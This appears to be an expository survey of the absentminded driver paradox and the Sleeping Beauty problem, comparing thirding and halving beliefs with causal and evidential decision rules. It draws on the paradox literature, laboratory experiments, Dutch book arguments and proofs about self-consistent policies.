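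The belief of 0.6 then follows from an ordinary application of Bayes' rule. If both agents continue with probability 2/3, a given agent acts first with probability 1/2, acts second with probability 1/3, and never acts with probability 1/6. An agent who finds himself at an intersection can rule out the last case, so his probability of being first is 1/2 divided by 5/6, or 0.6. In the only equilibrium where both agents behave alike, each continues with probability 2/3.

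The game also has an equilibrium that the driver cannot copy, in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. Half the time the agent who continues comes first and they get home, so the average payoff is 2. Piccione and Rubinstein object that Gilboa's model rules out by definition that the driver controls his later action, and that nobody on a motorway would think of himself as two people.

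In *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, Battigalli (1997) examines what a forgetful agent can tell its later self. The lamp robot would sometimes rather drive on and turn left at the door than stop as planned, but at the door it will have no sign that it deviated, so it will assume it followed the plan and turn right. Battigalli therefore tests a plan by letting the agent revise only its present action and its behaviour at information sets that the original plan would never reach. Every optimal plan passes this test, but so do some worse ones. In his example, the best plan is worth 4, and one worth 3.5 also passes. The driver has only one information set, and every plan reaches it, so the test allows him only one-time deviations.

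Piccione and Rubinstein accept this for teams that cannot communicate, but point out that an agent unable to pass on information might still pass on an order. An officer in the field may be unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery but still able to signal whether to fire. Likewise, a person might forget a long report but remember the conclusion he drew from it.

Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist, proposed a rule under which an agent reconsiders its plan only when it first reaches an information set. The driver is then certain that he is at the first intersection whenever he reconsiders, and the 2/3 plan passes even the frozen-belief test. Piccione and Rubinstein find this hard to understand. Perhaps the driver reasons that if he now wants to change his plan, he would have changed it at the first opportunity, so this must be the first. But then he should also draw conclusions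 when he does not want to change it, and in that case he could be at either intersection.

The economist Bart Lipman denied that there is one true way to model how a forgetful agent sees its situation. The figure of 4/9 comes from assuming that the driver will follow whatever policy he picks, both now and later. Lipman described this assumption as another approach and gave arguments for taking it seriously.

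Another puzzle remains even if the driver never considers changing his plan. Adam Grove and Halpern noticed that he values the trip at 4/3 in the bar, but at 1.6 on reaching an intersection, as he knew he would. In the bar he would consider 4/3 a fair exchange for the trip, but at the intersection he would refuse it. The value rises because he now averages over intersections instead of trips. A trip that ends in the disastrous area includes one intersection, while a trip that ends at home or at the motel includes two, so the better outcomes carry more weight.

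Aumann, Hart and Perry answered with a second example, *The Forgetful Passenger*, in which the traveller has no control over the car. The trip ends at A with probability 1/2, after one intersection, and at B or C with probability 1/4 each, after two. At each intersection the passenger can buy a lottery ticket for $30 that pays $100 if the trip ends at C. A single ticket bought at the start loses $5 on average. But a passenger who buys one at every intersection holds two tickets whenever he ends at C, and gains $5 on average. So he can refuse a ticket at the start and buy at every intersection without contradicting himself, because these are different bets. Likewise, an offer to buy the driver out at every intersection differs from the offer he considered in the bar.

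### A state that depends on the act

Piccione and Rubinstein suggest another solution, which is to stop maximising expected payoff in cases like this one, because being at the second intersection is not a state in Savage's sense. Savage's theory compares acts with the probabilities of the states held fixed. The driver cannot hold his chance of being at the second intersection fixed when choosing p, because it equals p/(1 + p). If he considers switching p from 2/3 to 1/3, the frozen-belief test has him use 0.4 for this chance, although it would be 0.25 under the new policy.

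The two possibilities are also not mutually exclusive over the whole trip, because the driver can reach both intersections. At p = 2/3, he expects to arrive at an intersection 5/3 times per trip, and the thirding rule divides by that number. Piccione and Rubinstein remark that the rule's resemblance to Bayes' rule is only notational.

The one-time deviation test only partly removes the difficulty. What the driver does now cannot change where he is now, so he can hold his belief fixed when evaluating this single act. But that belief still depends on his policy, which he has to know before he can apply the test.

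In *Rational updating at the crossroads*, Milano and Perea (2024) try to make states independent of acts again by changing what the driver is uncertain about. Before he sets out, he considers where his attention might lapse: at neither exit, at the first only, at the second only, or at both. If it lapses at an exit, he drives past that exit regardless of his plan and doesn't remember it. These four states are mutually exclusive, and his plan doesn't affect which one holds.

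If he plans to continue, he always reaches the motel, for a payoff of 1. If he plans to leave, he gets home when his attention lapses only at the first exit, reaches the motel when it lapses at both, and otherwise ends up in the bad area. Leaving is therefore better when

4 × P(first only) + P(both) > 1

Suppose the driver has a 0.3 probability of a lapse at only the first exit and a 0.2 probability of a lapse at both. In advance, the plan to leave is worth 1.4 and the plan to continue is worth 1. If he then notices an exit, he can rule out a lapse at both. The probability of a lapse at only the first exit rises to 0.3/0.8, so leaving is now worth 1.5, while continuing is still worth 1. He ranks the two plans as he did before, and Milano and Perea show that his ranking stays the same for any probabilities.

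Milano and Perea's version removes the conflict, but it also removes a central feature of the original problem. Piccione and Rubinstein's driver notices every intersection he reaches and then forgets it, and whether he reaches the second depends on his policy. Milano and Perea's driver fails to notice an exit, and which one he misses is purely a matter of chance. They acknowledge that this is a reformulation. It supports the diagnosis that dependence between act and state causes the conflict, but it doesn't settle what the original driver should do.

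Their second model keeps the original story but gives up independence. They pair each of the three destinations with two moments in time to get six possibilities. Seeing an exit rules out the one in which the driver has already left at the first exit. If his belief changes with the p he is considering, the best choice on the road is √(7/3) - 1, or about 0.53. They accept that this differs from the ex ante optimum of 2/3, because they think the driver has learned something. In *Remarks on the absentminded driver*, the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz also grants that the driver's evaluation changes on the road, but argues that the driver only seems to be in danger of abandoning the plan.

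### Experiments with people

Testing the paradox on people requires participants who have really forgotten. Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller, who ran the first experiment in 2002, noted that drugs might produce such forgetting, but they tested Gilboa's two-agent version instead. Each member of a pair made one exit decision without knowing whose came first. Behaviour came close to the mixed equilibrium when partners changed from round to round, but pairs that stayed together learned to have one member exit and the other continue.

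Deck and Sarangi (2006), in *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab*, doubted that this says much about a single forgetful person, because people may care about their partner's payoff. They overloaded participants' attention instead. They recruited 54 students at the University of Arkansas and ran the experiment in busy places such as the student union. In each of 30 five-second periods, a participant saw a road map and chose whether to exit or stay on the road, while also matching letters for money. Each of the 15 maps appeared twice, and the participant's first choice applied to the first exit and the second choice to the second exit. In a memory test afterwards, participants recognised an average of 7.53 of 14 maps correctly, compared with the 7 expected from guessing.

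One map paid $1 for leaving at the first exit, $5 for leaving at the second and $2 for staying to the end, which are the driver's payoffs plus 1. Of the 51 people who answered it both times, 65 per cent left at the first exit and 22 per cent stayed to the end. In a later phase, participants chose a single action to apply at both exits. On this map, 54 per cent chose to stay, although they had left at the first exit when deciding under pressure.

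The result is weaker evidence for the paradox than it seems. On a map with payoffs of $2, $5 and $4, where staying is best both in advance and at an intersection, 64 per cent also took the first exit. Some participants may therefore have exited because they were hurrying and chose the largest number on the screen. The comparison with the later phase is also uneven, because participants in that phase had to choose one action for both exits, while under pressure they could choose differently at each.

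Levati, Uhl and Zultan (2013), in *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies*, raised that second problem and designed an experiment to avoid it. Their 144 participants, students in Jena, filled an imaginary urn with 100 balls marked "exit" or "continue", and the computer drew from it at each intersection. This let them choose any probability of continuing, with no time limit, both when planning and when deciding on the road. In the planning stage they chose once for each of 56 maps. On the road they made 144 decisions, meeting each map twice, mixed in with others. Half the participants forgot because there were so many maps. For the rest, the computer decided at random which of their two choices applied to which intersection, so memory could not help them.

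In all ten payoff patterns that had the structure of the paradox, and in all four versions of the experiment, participants continued less often on the road than they had planned. The difference was significant at the 10 per cent level in 37 of the 40 comparisons. Their average probability of continuing on the road was 69.0 per cent of the planned level when they forgot through overload, and 85.1 per cent when the computer shuffled their choices.

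One pattern had payoffs of 0, 40 and 10, ten times the driver's. With overload, the average probability of continuing fell from 78 to 44 per cent in one version and from 77 to 53 per cent in the other. With shuffling, it fell only from 74 to 69 per cent and from 80 to 76 per cent, and the second drop was not significant.

A fall of this kind does not by itself count against Aumann and colleagues. These participants had planned to continue more often than the optimal 67 per cent, and someone who expects to continue that often at the other intersection does better by exiting now. The results were more telling with payoffs of 20, 50 and 30, for which the optimum is to continue 75 per cent of the time. With overload, participants planned to continue 63 or 64 per cent of the time, so under the one-time deviation test they should have continued more often on the road. They continued less often,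 at 42 and 50 per cent, which fits the frozen-belief calculation better.

But neither calculation explains everything the participants did. Levati and colleagues asked half of them to guess which intersection they were at. Those who guessed the second were more likely to exit, even when the computer had shuffled the choices and the guess was no better than chance. In another pattern, with payoffs of 50, 10 and 30, always exiting is best by any reasoning. Participants planned to continue only 2 per cent of the time, but while driving they continued 23 per cent of the time, which would have been the right choice if they had known they were at the second intersection. Levati and colleagues suggest that forgetful people sometimes act as if they knew where they were.

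## Which rule of belief fits which rule of choice

If the driver continues with probability p = 2/3, he believes he is at the first intersection with probability 0.6 under the thirding rule and 2/3 under the halving rule. To choose between exiting and continuing, he needs one of these probabilities and a rule of choice, which specifies what his choice here implies about his choice at the other intersection. He cannot pick the two rules separately, because each rule of belief leads him to the best policy when combined with one rule of choice and away from it when combined with the other.

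### Thirding and halving

The thirding rule, under which belief is proportional to expected visits, has a general form. Let o be the agent's current observation, and let P(h | π) be the probability that it reaches the decision point h under its policy π. Then

P(h | o) = P(h | π) / Σ P(h′ | π), summed over all decision points h′ where the agent observes o

The sum is the expected number of times the agent observes o in a run, so it can exceed 1.

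Under the halving rule, the agent starts from whole runs. It discards those in which o never occurs and rescales the others:

P(z | o) = P(z | π) / P(o | π), for every run z in which o occurs

Here P(o | π) is the probability that o occurs at least once. If o occurs n times in z, each occurrence gets probability P(z | o)/n. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) states both rules in this general form. Piccione and Rubinstein had introduced them as "consistency" and "Z-consistency". They worked with thirding but also found halving reasonable, and had no firm view about which was right.

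The names come from the Sleeping Beauty problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga brought into the literature in 2000. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and Tuesday, and a drug makes her forget the Monday waking. She knows all this, but when she wakes, she can't tell which day it is. How strongly should she then believe that the coin landed heads?

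| | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirding | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Halving | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Each of the three wakings happens with probability 1/2, so thirding gives them equal credence. Halving gives each result of the toss a credence of 1/2 and splits the tails half between the two days.

Beauty makes no decisions in this story, but the driver's beliefs about where he is depend on his own policy. If he continues at each intersection with probability p, thirding gives him a probability of 1/(1 + p) of being at the first. Halving gives 1 - p/2, because the run that ends at the first exit has probability 1 - p and puts all its weight on the first intersection, while the longer runs have a combined probability of p and put half their weight there. If he decides by tossing a fair coin at each intersection, he should be 2/3 confident of being at the first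 under thirding and 3/4 confident under halving.

The rules can disagree only if the agent is absentminded. Otherwise, an observation occurs at most once in a run, so the expected number of visits equals the probability of a visit, and a run's probability never has to be split among several visits.

Philosophers have argued about Beauty's belief for a quarter of a century without bringing in decisions. Elga reasoned that the researchers could just as well toss the coin on Monday night, so if Beauty learned that it was Monday, she should think heads and tails equally likely. Given tails, she has no reason to favour one day over the other. Together, these premises imply that all three wakings are equally likely. David Lewis replied that waking gives Beauty no relevant evidence, since she knew on Sunday that she would wake whatever happened, so her probability for heads should stay at 1/2.

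Lewis also held that if she then learns it is Monday, she should raise her belief in heads to 2/3, which is 1/2 divided by 3/4. The halving rule defined above avoids this odd result. Her belief stays at 1/2 because each run contains exactly one Monday waking. Theorists call the rule *double* halving because her belief is 1/2 both before and after she learns the day.

Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, defends Lewis's version. Suppose a game with a fair coin pays 1 for heads and 2 for tails. Over many tosses, a third of the winnings come from heads, but the probability of heads is still 1/2. Zhang argues that counting wakings confuses the weight of an event with its probability in the same way. A thirder can answer that Beauty is asking about the waking she is in now, and that nothing in the game corresponds to this. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*,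 argues against Lewis's version with a case in which Beauty dreams. While dreaming, she believes in heads to degree 1/2. When she then learns that the researchers have woken her today, principles that Lewis's followers accept require her degree of belief to drop below 1/2.

### Two ways to evaluate a choice

A causal decision theorist at an intersection applies the one-time deviation test, taking his beliefs from his existing policy π. The value of an action a is

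Σ P(h | o) × U(h, a), summed over all decision points h where he observes o

where U(h, a) is the expected payoff of taking a at h and following π from then on.

An evidential decision theorist regards the choice he makes now as a sign of what he does whenever he is in the same situation. The choice he evaluates is a probability of continuing, since a single random draw carries no such evidence. Let π′ be his policy with the new choice at every moment where he observes o. Its value is

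Σ P(z | o, π′) × u(z), summed over all runs z in which o occurs

where u(z) is the payoff of the run. The belief now comes from π′, so it moves with the choice he is considering.

The frozen-belief test follows neither formula, and switching to halving does not fix it. At p = 2/3, a halver's best new probability is 5/12, and if he keeps reconsidering, he settles at 1/2 instead of the thirder's 4/9. For this test, Piccione and Rubinstein were right that the conflict does not depend on thirding.

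### Four pairings at the intersection

Under CDT with thirding, exiting is worth 4 if this is the second intersection and nothing otherwise, which makes 4p/(1 + p). Continuing is worth 4(1 - p) + p = 4 - 3p at the first intersection and 1 at the second:

[(4 - 3p) + p] / (1 + p) = (4 - 2p)/(1 + p)

The policy is self-consistent when the two are equal. That requires 4p = 4 - 2p, so p = 2/3, the best policy.

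Under EDT with halving, every trip includes at least one intersection, so on seeing one the driver rules out no runs and each keeps the probability it had in the bar. He maximises

4p(1 - p) + p² = 4p - 3p²

This is the ex ante value itself, so he also chooses 2/3.

With EDT and thirding, the runs that go past the first intersection count twice, because each includes two visits:

[2 × 4p(1 - p) + 2 × p²] / (1 + p) = (8p - 6p²)/(1 + p)

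This peaks at √(7/3) - 1, or about 0.53, the same figure that Milano and Perea reached in their second model.

With CDT and halving, exiting is worth 4 × p/2 = 2p. Continuing is worth

(1 - p/2)(4 - 3p) + p/2 = 4 - 4.5p + 1.5p²

Setting the two equal gives 1.5p² - 6.5p + 4 = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is about 0.74.

| Choice | Belief | Policy p | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Thirding | 2/3 | 1.333 |
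| EDT | Halving | 2/3 | 1.333 |
| EDT | Thirding | 0.53 | 1.275 |
| CDT | Halving | 0.74 | 1.316 |

The two successful pairings give different results if the driver cannot randomise. An evidential halver keeps to the plan he made in the bar, but a causal thirder has no plan he can keep.

The mismatches arise because the agent's policy acts twice in a run with two visits, and the calculation has to count this repetition exactly once. A thirder counts it in his beliefs, by giving the run a share of belief for each visit. An evidential theorist counts it in his choice, by supposing that he acts the same way on each visit. Someone who does both counts the repetition twice, and someone who does neither leaves it out.

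Conitzer (2015) gives examples that isolate this effect in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, a paper on beliefs about one's own place in the world. In one, Beauty presses Left or Right at each waking. Left pays 3 if the coin landed heads, and Right pays 2 if it landed tails. She should always press Right, which earns 2 on average because she is paid on both days if the coin landed tails. Always pressing Left earns 1.5 on average. But a causal halver thinks heads and tails are equally likely and considers only the present waking, so she prefers Left, which she expects to pay 1.5, to Right, which she expects to pay 1.

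If the payoff for Left rises to 5, always pressing Left earns 2.5 on average and becomes the better policy. An evidential thirder still prefers Right, because she values Left at 1/3 × 5 = 5/3 and Right at 2/3 × 4 = 8/3. She doubles the tails payoffs once in her beliefs and again in her forecast of what she will earn, so she gives a tails payoff four times the weight of a heads payoff, when the correct factor is two.

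The choice of belief rule can matter even when the agent forgets nothing. In Newcomb's problem, an agent may take an opaque box alone or together with a clear box that holds $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, model a predictor that is right 75 per cent of the time as one that tosses a coin. On heads, it fills the opaque box at random. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulated agent takes only the opaque box.

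An agent that cannot tell whether it is the simulation decides once on heads and twice on tails, like Sleeping Beauty. A thirder believes with probability 1/3 that it is the simulation, and a halver with probability 1/4. With $1 million at stake, a causal agent with either belief takes only the opaque box. If the predictor offers $2,500 instead, taking only the opaque box is worth $1,875 on average, judged in advance, and taking both is worth $1,625. A causal thirder believes that leaving the clear box has a 1/3 chance of gaining $2,500 and a 2/3 chance of losing $1,000, so it correctly takes only the opaque box. A causal halver puts those chances at 1/4 and 3/4, expects to lose $125 by leaving the clear box, and takes both.

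### Why evidential halving recovers the plan

The match between evidential halving and the ex ante ranking holds well beyond the driver. Caspar Oesterheld, a co-author of both the 2023 and the 2024 paper, has given a short proof. Let n(z) be the number of times that o occurs in the run z. An evidential halver who observes o wants the choice that maximises

Σ [P(z | π′) / (n(z) × P(o | π′))] × u(z), summed over every moment in every run where o occurs

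Each run appears in this sum n(z) times, each time with the factor 1/n(z), so the two cancel. The term P(o | π′) is the same for every choice at o, because the agent cannot act on an observation before making it, so it does not affect how the choices rank. This leaves the sum of P(z | π′) × u(z) over the runs in which o occurs. All other runs contribute the same amount whatever the choice at o is, because the agent never uses that choice in them. Adding them therefore leaves the ranking unchanged and makes the sum equal to the ex ante value of π′.

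An evidential halver therefore ranks its options at o as it would have before the run, with its policy at all other observations fixed. If the problem has only one observation, the agent is ranking whole policies and finds the best one. If there are several, it may settle on a policy that it could improve only by changing more than one choice at once. Tewolde and colleagues compare this agent to a team with one member for each information set, in which all members share a payoff and none can raise it by changing only their own choice.

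One critic objected that this proof doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs about where it is. The agent divides each run's weight among its moments and then adds the pieces up again, so the division has no effect. The objection is correct, and it applies to unequal splits too. If the driver assigned all of a run's weight to its first intersection, or all of it to its last, he would still maximise 4p - 3p². The success of evidential halving therefore supports weighting whole runs by their ex ante probability, but it doesn't support any particular belief about which intersection the driver is at. A causal theorist does need such a belief, because exiting is right at one intersection and disastrous at the other.

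The critic also thought that discarding the runs in which o never occurs was pointless, and harmful if it stops the agent from coordinating with moments when it observes something else. Without that step, the calculation comes close to updateless decision theory. Oesterheld conceded that the step makes no mathematical sense, but included it to get a version of EDT with beliefs about one's location, which people generally expect EDT to have.

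### Bets against Sleeping Beauty

A betting argument is meant to settle what Beauty should believe by showing that one of the answers would lose her money. Piccione and Rubinstein devised one against halving, in a decision problem with the same structure as hers. Each time Beauty wakes, she can take a bet that wins $1.10 if the coin landed heads and loses $1 if it landed tails. A halver who considers only the current waking expects to gain 5 cents, so she accepts every time. She wins $1.10 after heads but loses $2 after tails, when she wakes twice, for an average loss of 45 cents.

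A stronger argument is a Dutch book, a set of bets that the agent would accept one by one although together they guarantee a loss. *Beauty and the bets* (Hitchcock, 2004) uses one to argue for a credence of 1/3 in heads. On Sunday, Beauty accepts a bet that gains 15 on tails and loses 15 on heads. At every waking, a bookmaker offers her a bet that gains 10 on heads and loses 10 on tails. A causal halver regards each bet as fair, and a tiny bonus would make her accept them all. If the coin lands heads, she loses 15 and gains 10, and if it lands tails, she gains 15 and loses 10 twice, so she loses 5 either way.

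Hitchcock required that the bookmaker know nothing that Beauty doesn't, and suggested that he sleep and wake when she does. This rules out a similar-looking trick against thirders, in which the bookmaker offers the second bet on Monday only. If Beauty understood the scheme, she would infer from the offer that it was Monday and turn down the bet.

An evidential halver avoids Hitchcock's Dutch book. She reasons that if she accepts the bet now, she also accepts it on the other day, if there is one. Accepting therefore gives her an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 20, so she refuses. She turns down Piccione and Rubinstein's deal by the same reasoning.

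In 2010 the philosopher R. A. Briggs showed that evidential thirders are also vulnerable to a Dutch book. On Sunday, Beauty accepts a bet that gains 15 on heads and loses 15 on tails. At each waking, she can accept another that loses 20 on heads and gains 5 on tails. An evidential thirder sees a 1/3 chance of losing 20 and a 2/3 chance of gaining 5 twice, so she considers the bet fair. If she accepts every bet, she again loses 5 whichever way the coin lands.

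Briggs also proved that the remaining pairings, the causal thirder and the evidential halver, avoid Dutch books. Suppose a bet pays X at each waking in a given run, the run has prior probability P, and Beauty wakes N times in it. A causal thirder weights the run by P × N and counts one payoff of X. An evidential halver weights it by P and counts N payoffs. Both therefore accept the bet exactly when the sum of P × N × X over all runs is positive, and anyone who bets this way is immune to Dutch books.

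Briggs found the same pattern by scoring beliefs for accuracy, with no money involved. Let x be Beauty's belief in heads and let her penalty be the square of her error. If the penalties at separate wakings add up, she expects a total of

½(1 - x)² + ½ × 2x²

which is smallest at x = 1/3. If the penalties within a run are averaged instead, the 2 disappears and the best x is 1/2. In Briggs's view, a causal theorist should care about the total and an evidential theorist about the average. So neither the bets nor the scores favour a rule of belief until one has chosen a rule of choice.

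One consideration Briggs raises against halving does not depend on decision theory. Suppose the researchers show Beauty a red paper on one day and a blue paper on the other, in an order decided by a second coin. The colour has nothing to do with the first coin. Yet once she sees either colour, at most one moment in any run matches what she sees, so halving agrees with thirding and her belief in heads falls to 1/3. Briggs counts this against halving because an irrelevant detail changes its answer.

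### Rooms that differ only in colour

The proofs by Oesterheld and Briggs both assume that an agent's choice is evidence only about moments with the same observation. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) exploits this assumption with a variant in which Beauty wakes on both days and can see the colour of her room. One coin toss determines whether Monday's room is white or black. Another determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour.

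Before the experiment, she can pay 20 for a bet that returns 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, but never in a grey one, she can pay 24 for a bet that returns 33 if Tuesday's room is not grey. The four possible runs are equally likely, and the table shows what she gains or loses if she accepts every bet.

| | White, then grey | White, then black | Black, then white | Black, then grey |
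|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | +22 | -20 | -20 | +22 |
| Monday's bet | -24 | +9 | +9 | -24 |
| Tuesday's bet | none | +9 | +9 | none |
| Total | -2 | -2 | -2 | -2 |

If she wakes in a white room, she could be in any of three runs. Each contains one white room, so thirders and halvers both assign 1/3 to each run. A causal theorist expects the bet to return 2/3 × 33 = 22, less than its price of 24, and declines it.

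An evidential theorist treats accepting in a white room as strong evidence that she would also accept in a black one, because the two situations mirror each other. She therefore sees a 2/3 chance of winning 9 twice and a 1/3 chance of losing 24. Her expected gain is 12 - 8 = 4, so she accepts. She would do the same in a black room, so she loses 2 for certain.

According to Conitzer, her mistake is to judge her black-room bets from a biased sample. Because she has seen white, she has ruled out the run "black, then grey", the only one in which accepting in a black room costs her money. Before the experiment, the expected loss from a policy of accepting the waking bets is 3.

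A causal thirder would say that evidential halvers make two errors. Evidential halvers count the effect of an action once for every similar moment, and they don't assign a higher probability to a run because it contains several moments they cannot tell apart. In the original Sleeping Beauty problem, the similar moments are also indistinguishable, so the errors cancel. Moments in the white and black rooms are similar but distinguishable, so only the error about effects remains.

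An evidential theorist could escape the argument by treating her choice in a white room as no evidence about what she would choose in a black one. The formula above does this by definition, since it changes the policy at only one observation. Conitzer finds this unappealing because, if we saw someone treat a person on her left kindly, it would be absurd to expect her to be kind only to people on her left. Beauty might have some special reason to think that colour affects her decisions, but one case in which she has no such reason is enough for the argument.

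Oesterheld has suggested another solution, in which an agent counts itself as possibly being anything whose behaviour perfectly matches its own. Beauty would then consider all four runs even in a white room, value the waking bet at -3, and decline it. But when working out where she might be, she would have to ignore the colour she can see.

The problem also arises without forgetting. Conitzer replaces the single Beauty with two psychological twins who bet from a joint account. One twin wakes in the white rooms and the other in the black, and they lose on the same bets even though their memories are intact.

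### Bad bets without bad beliefs

All these arguments infer from a costly choice that something is wrong with the chooser, but her beliefs may not be the problem. Conitzer shows this with a game that has no coin toss. Beauty wakes on three days and presses Left or Right each time. She earns $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if twice and $100 if three times. Everyone agrees that she should think the three days equally likely.

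Suppose she is a causal theorist and is sure that she does the same thing on both other days. If she presses Left on those days, pressing Right now raises her earnings from $200 to $300. If she presses Right on those days, pressing Right now raises her earnings from $0 to $100. Either way she presses Right, and since she reasons identically each time, she collects $100 instead of the $200 she could have had by always pressing Left.

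Conitzer then adds a biased coin. With 99 per cent probability, Beauty plays the same game as before; otherwise, she earns $100 each time she presses Left. A Beauty with the correct belief still presses Right. One who has the odds backwards, and is 99 per cent sure that she is in the second game, presses Left every time and earns more on average, but this does not make her belief correct.

Beauty has trouble coordinating because the effect of each press depends on the others. Conitzer therefore restricts attention to additive games, in which Beauty's actions don't affect her later wakings or what she observes then, and each action adds its own amount to the total payoff. In every such game, a causal thirder earns the highest possible ex ante payoff, while a causal halver sometimes does not, as the example with payoffs of 3 and 2 shows. Ordinary bets on a coin are additive, so the warning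 does not refute Hitchcock's Dutch book argument. The driver's problem is not additive, because a driver who exits at the first intersection never reaches the second.

A halver can still reply by denying that a choice made on waking has to maximise what she would have wanted on Sunday, or by rejecting causal decision theory. Zhang rejects causal decision theory, arguing that it does not suit Beauty's situation and that, without it, thirders are the ones exposed to a Dutch book. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* defends halvers more directly, arguing that being open to a Dutch book does not make Beauty irrational.

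*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* supports evidential thirders by arguing against what it calls pragmatism, the view that beliefs are reasonable only if the actions they lead to meet the standards of decision theory. Someone who rejects pragmatism can accept that evidential thirders bet at odds that differ from their beliefs and still hold that the beliefs are right. But betting behaviour is then much weaker evidence about belief, whichever side it seems to favour.

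Conitzer looked for a case in which beliefs and actions would have to agree. He considered a Sleeping Beauty who cares only about the next few minutes and receives chocolate immediately after each choice. She therefore doesn't care whether her current choice affects, or is evidence about, what she does on other days. But he doubted that such a restricted case could teach us much more about the right belief than the original puzzle, in which she makes no decisions.

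## Why the best policy passes the state-level test, and why worse ones can too

A causal thirder who reaches an intersection with the policy p = 2/3 has no reason to change it, and 2/3 is also the policy he would choose in the bar. In every problem with imperfect recall, the gain from a one-time deviation, multiplied by the expected number of visits, equals the rate at which the ex ante value changes as the agent shifts its policy slightly towards the new action. At the best policy, this rate is not positive for any available shift, so no one-time deviation looks better. But the same is true of some much worse policies, so they pass the test too.

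### From a single deviation to a slope

The ex ante value of a policy π is

V(π) = Σ P(z | π) × u(z), summed over all runs z

where u(z) is the payoff of the run. P(z | π) is a product with one factor for each step: chance's probability where chance moves, and the policy's probability where the agent moves.

Let x be the probability that the agent takes action a after observation o. Suppose we raise x slightly and leave every other probability unchanged, so that the probabilities at o temporarily add up to a little more than one. If the agent takes a after o three times in some run z, then P(z | π) contains x × x × x. By the product rule, the slope of P(z | π) in x is a sum of three terms, each with one of these three factors left out.

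Leaving out the factor that belongs to a decision point h gives the probability the run would have if the agent were certain to take a at h and followed π everywhere else. That is P(h | π), the probability of reaching h, times the probability of getting from there to the end of the run after taking a. Multiplying by the payoffs and adding up all runs that take a at h gives P(h | π) × U(h, a), where U(h, a) is again the expected payoff of taking a at h and following π from then on. So the whole slope is

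Σ P(h | π) × U(h, a), summed over all decision points h where the agent observes o

Let N(o) be the expected number of times the agent observes o in a run. Under the thirding rule, its belief that it is at h is P(h | π)/N(o). The slope is therefore

N(o) × Σ P(h | o) × U(h, a)

and the sum is the value that a causal thirder gives to action a.

Since the probabilities at o must in fact add up to one, the agent can raise one only by lowering another. If it moves a small probability ε from action b to action a, the ex ante value changes by approximately

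ε × N(o) × (value of a - value of b)

The bracket is the gain from doing a instead of b just this once.

A test of one action can predict the effect of changing a policy, even though a policy acts at every visit, because ε is small. If ε is 0.01, the change makes a difference at about one visit in a hundred, and at both of two given visits in only about one run in ten thousand. Nearly all of its effect therefore comes from runs in which it makes a difference once. The more often the agent passes through h, the more likely that visit is to be at h, and the thirding rule describes exactly this distribution of visits.

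### The slope in the driver's problem

For the driver, V = 4p - 3p², so the slope is 4 - 6p. Suppose he continues with probability p₁ at the first intersection and p₂ at the second. His ex ante value is then 4p₁ - 3p₁p₂. Its slope is 4 - 3p₂ when only p₁ changes and -3p₁ when only p₂ changes. He cannot tell the intersections apart, so both probabilities are p and the two slopes add up to 4 - 6p.

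On the road, he reaches the first intersection once per trip, and continuing there yields 4 - 3p more than exiting. He reaches the second an average of p times per trip, and continuing there yields 3 less than exiting. Weighting each difference by its average number of visits and adding the results gives (4 - 3p) - 3p, the same slope.

At p = 1/2, for example, the driver expects to meet 1.5 intersections. Continuing once is worth 2 and exiting once is worth 4/3, so the gain from continuing is 2/3. Multiplying this by 1.5 gives 1, which equals the slope 4 - 6p. Raising p to 0.51 should therefore add about 0.01 to his ex ante value, which in fact rises from 1.25 to 1.2597. The increase is 0.0003 less than 0.01 because p changes at both intersections at once.

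The same calculation shows that the frozen-belief test settles at 4/9 because it counts the change at the second intersection twice. The possibility of being at the first intersection contributes 4 - 6p, and the possibility of being at the second adds another -3p. The total is 4 - 9p, which is zero at p = 4/9.

Piccione and Rubinstein give an example in which the best policy is deterministic and the two tests still disagree. The agent chooses twice under one observation and a third time under another. It earns 1 for going left every time, 3 for going left once and then right twice, and nothing otherwise. Always going left is best. But at the repeated observation, the agent thinks it is equally likely to be making the first or the second choice, so a plan to go right from now on appears to be worth 1.5. A single right turn followed by the old plan is worth nothing, so the agent keeps going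 left under the one-time deviation test.

### Every optimal policy is self-consistent

Suppose an optimal policy uses action b at an observation o that the agent makes with positive probability, although a one-time switch to action a looks better. Then N(o) is positive, so moving a small enough probability from b to a raises the ex ante value, which contradicts the policy's optimality. So every optimal policy is self-consistent. If the agent never makes observation o under its policy, N(o) is zero and the test imposes no condition there.

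This is Proposition 3 in Piccione and Rubinstein's 1997 paper, which proves it by comparing the same slopes. In 2016 AI alignment researcher Jessica Taylor proved a version for memoryless environments, which resemble a POMDP whose agent has a memoryless policy. Her proof requires only that the expected number of steps be finite, so it covers an agent that might go round a loop any number of times. She also left the thirding beliefs as visit counts instead of rescaling them to add up to one, so the proof handles observations the agent never makes.

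Oesterheld and Conitzer later extended the result to describe exactly which policies are self-consistent. As Cooper and colleagues restate it for an agent with a single observation, a policy is self-consistent if and only if the ex ante value has no positive slope in the direction of any action.

A self-consistent policy therefore always exists, because the ex ante value varies smoothly with the probabilities and must reach a maximum. These results assume that the agent can change its probabilities by small amounts, so they do not apply to the driver who cannot randomise.

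### Self-consistent policies that are not optimal

An agent makes two choices and has forgotten the first by the time it makes the second. It earns 2 if it goes right both times, 1 if it goes left both times, and 0 otherwise. Suppose its policy is always to go left. Going right at just one of the choices would reduce its payoff from 1 to 0, so the policy is self-consistent, even though always going right would earn 2.

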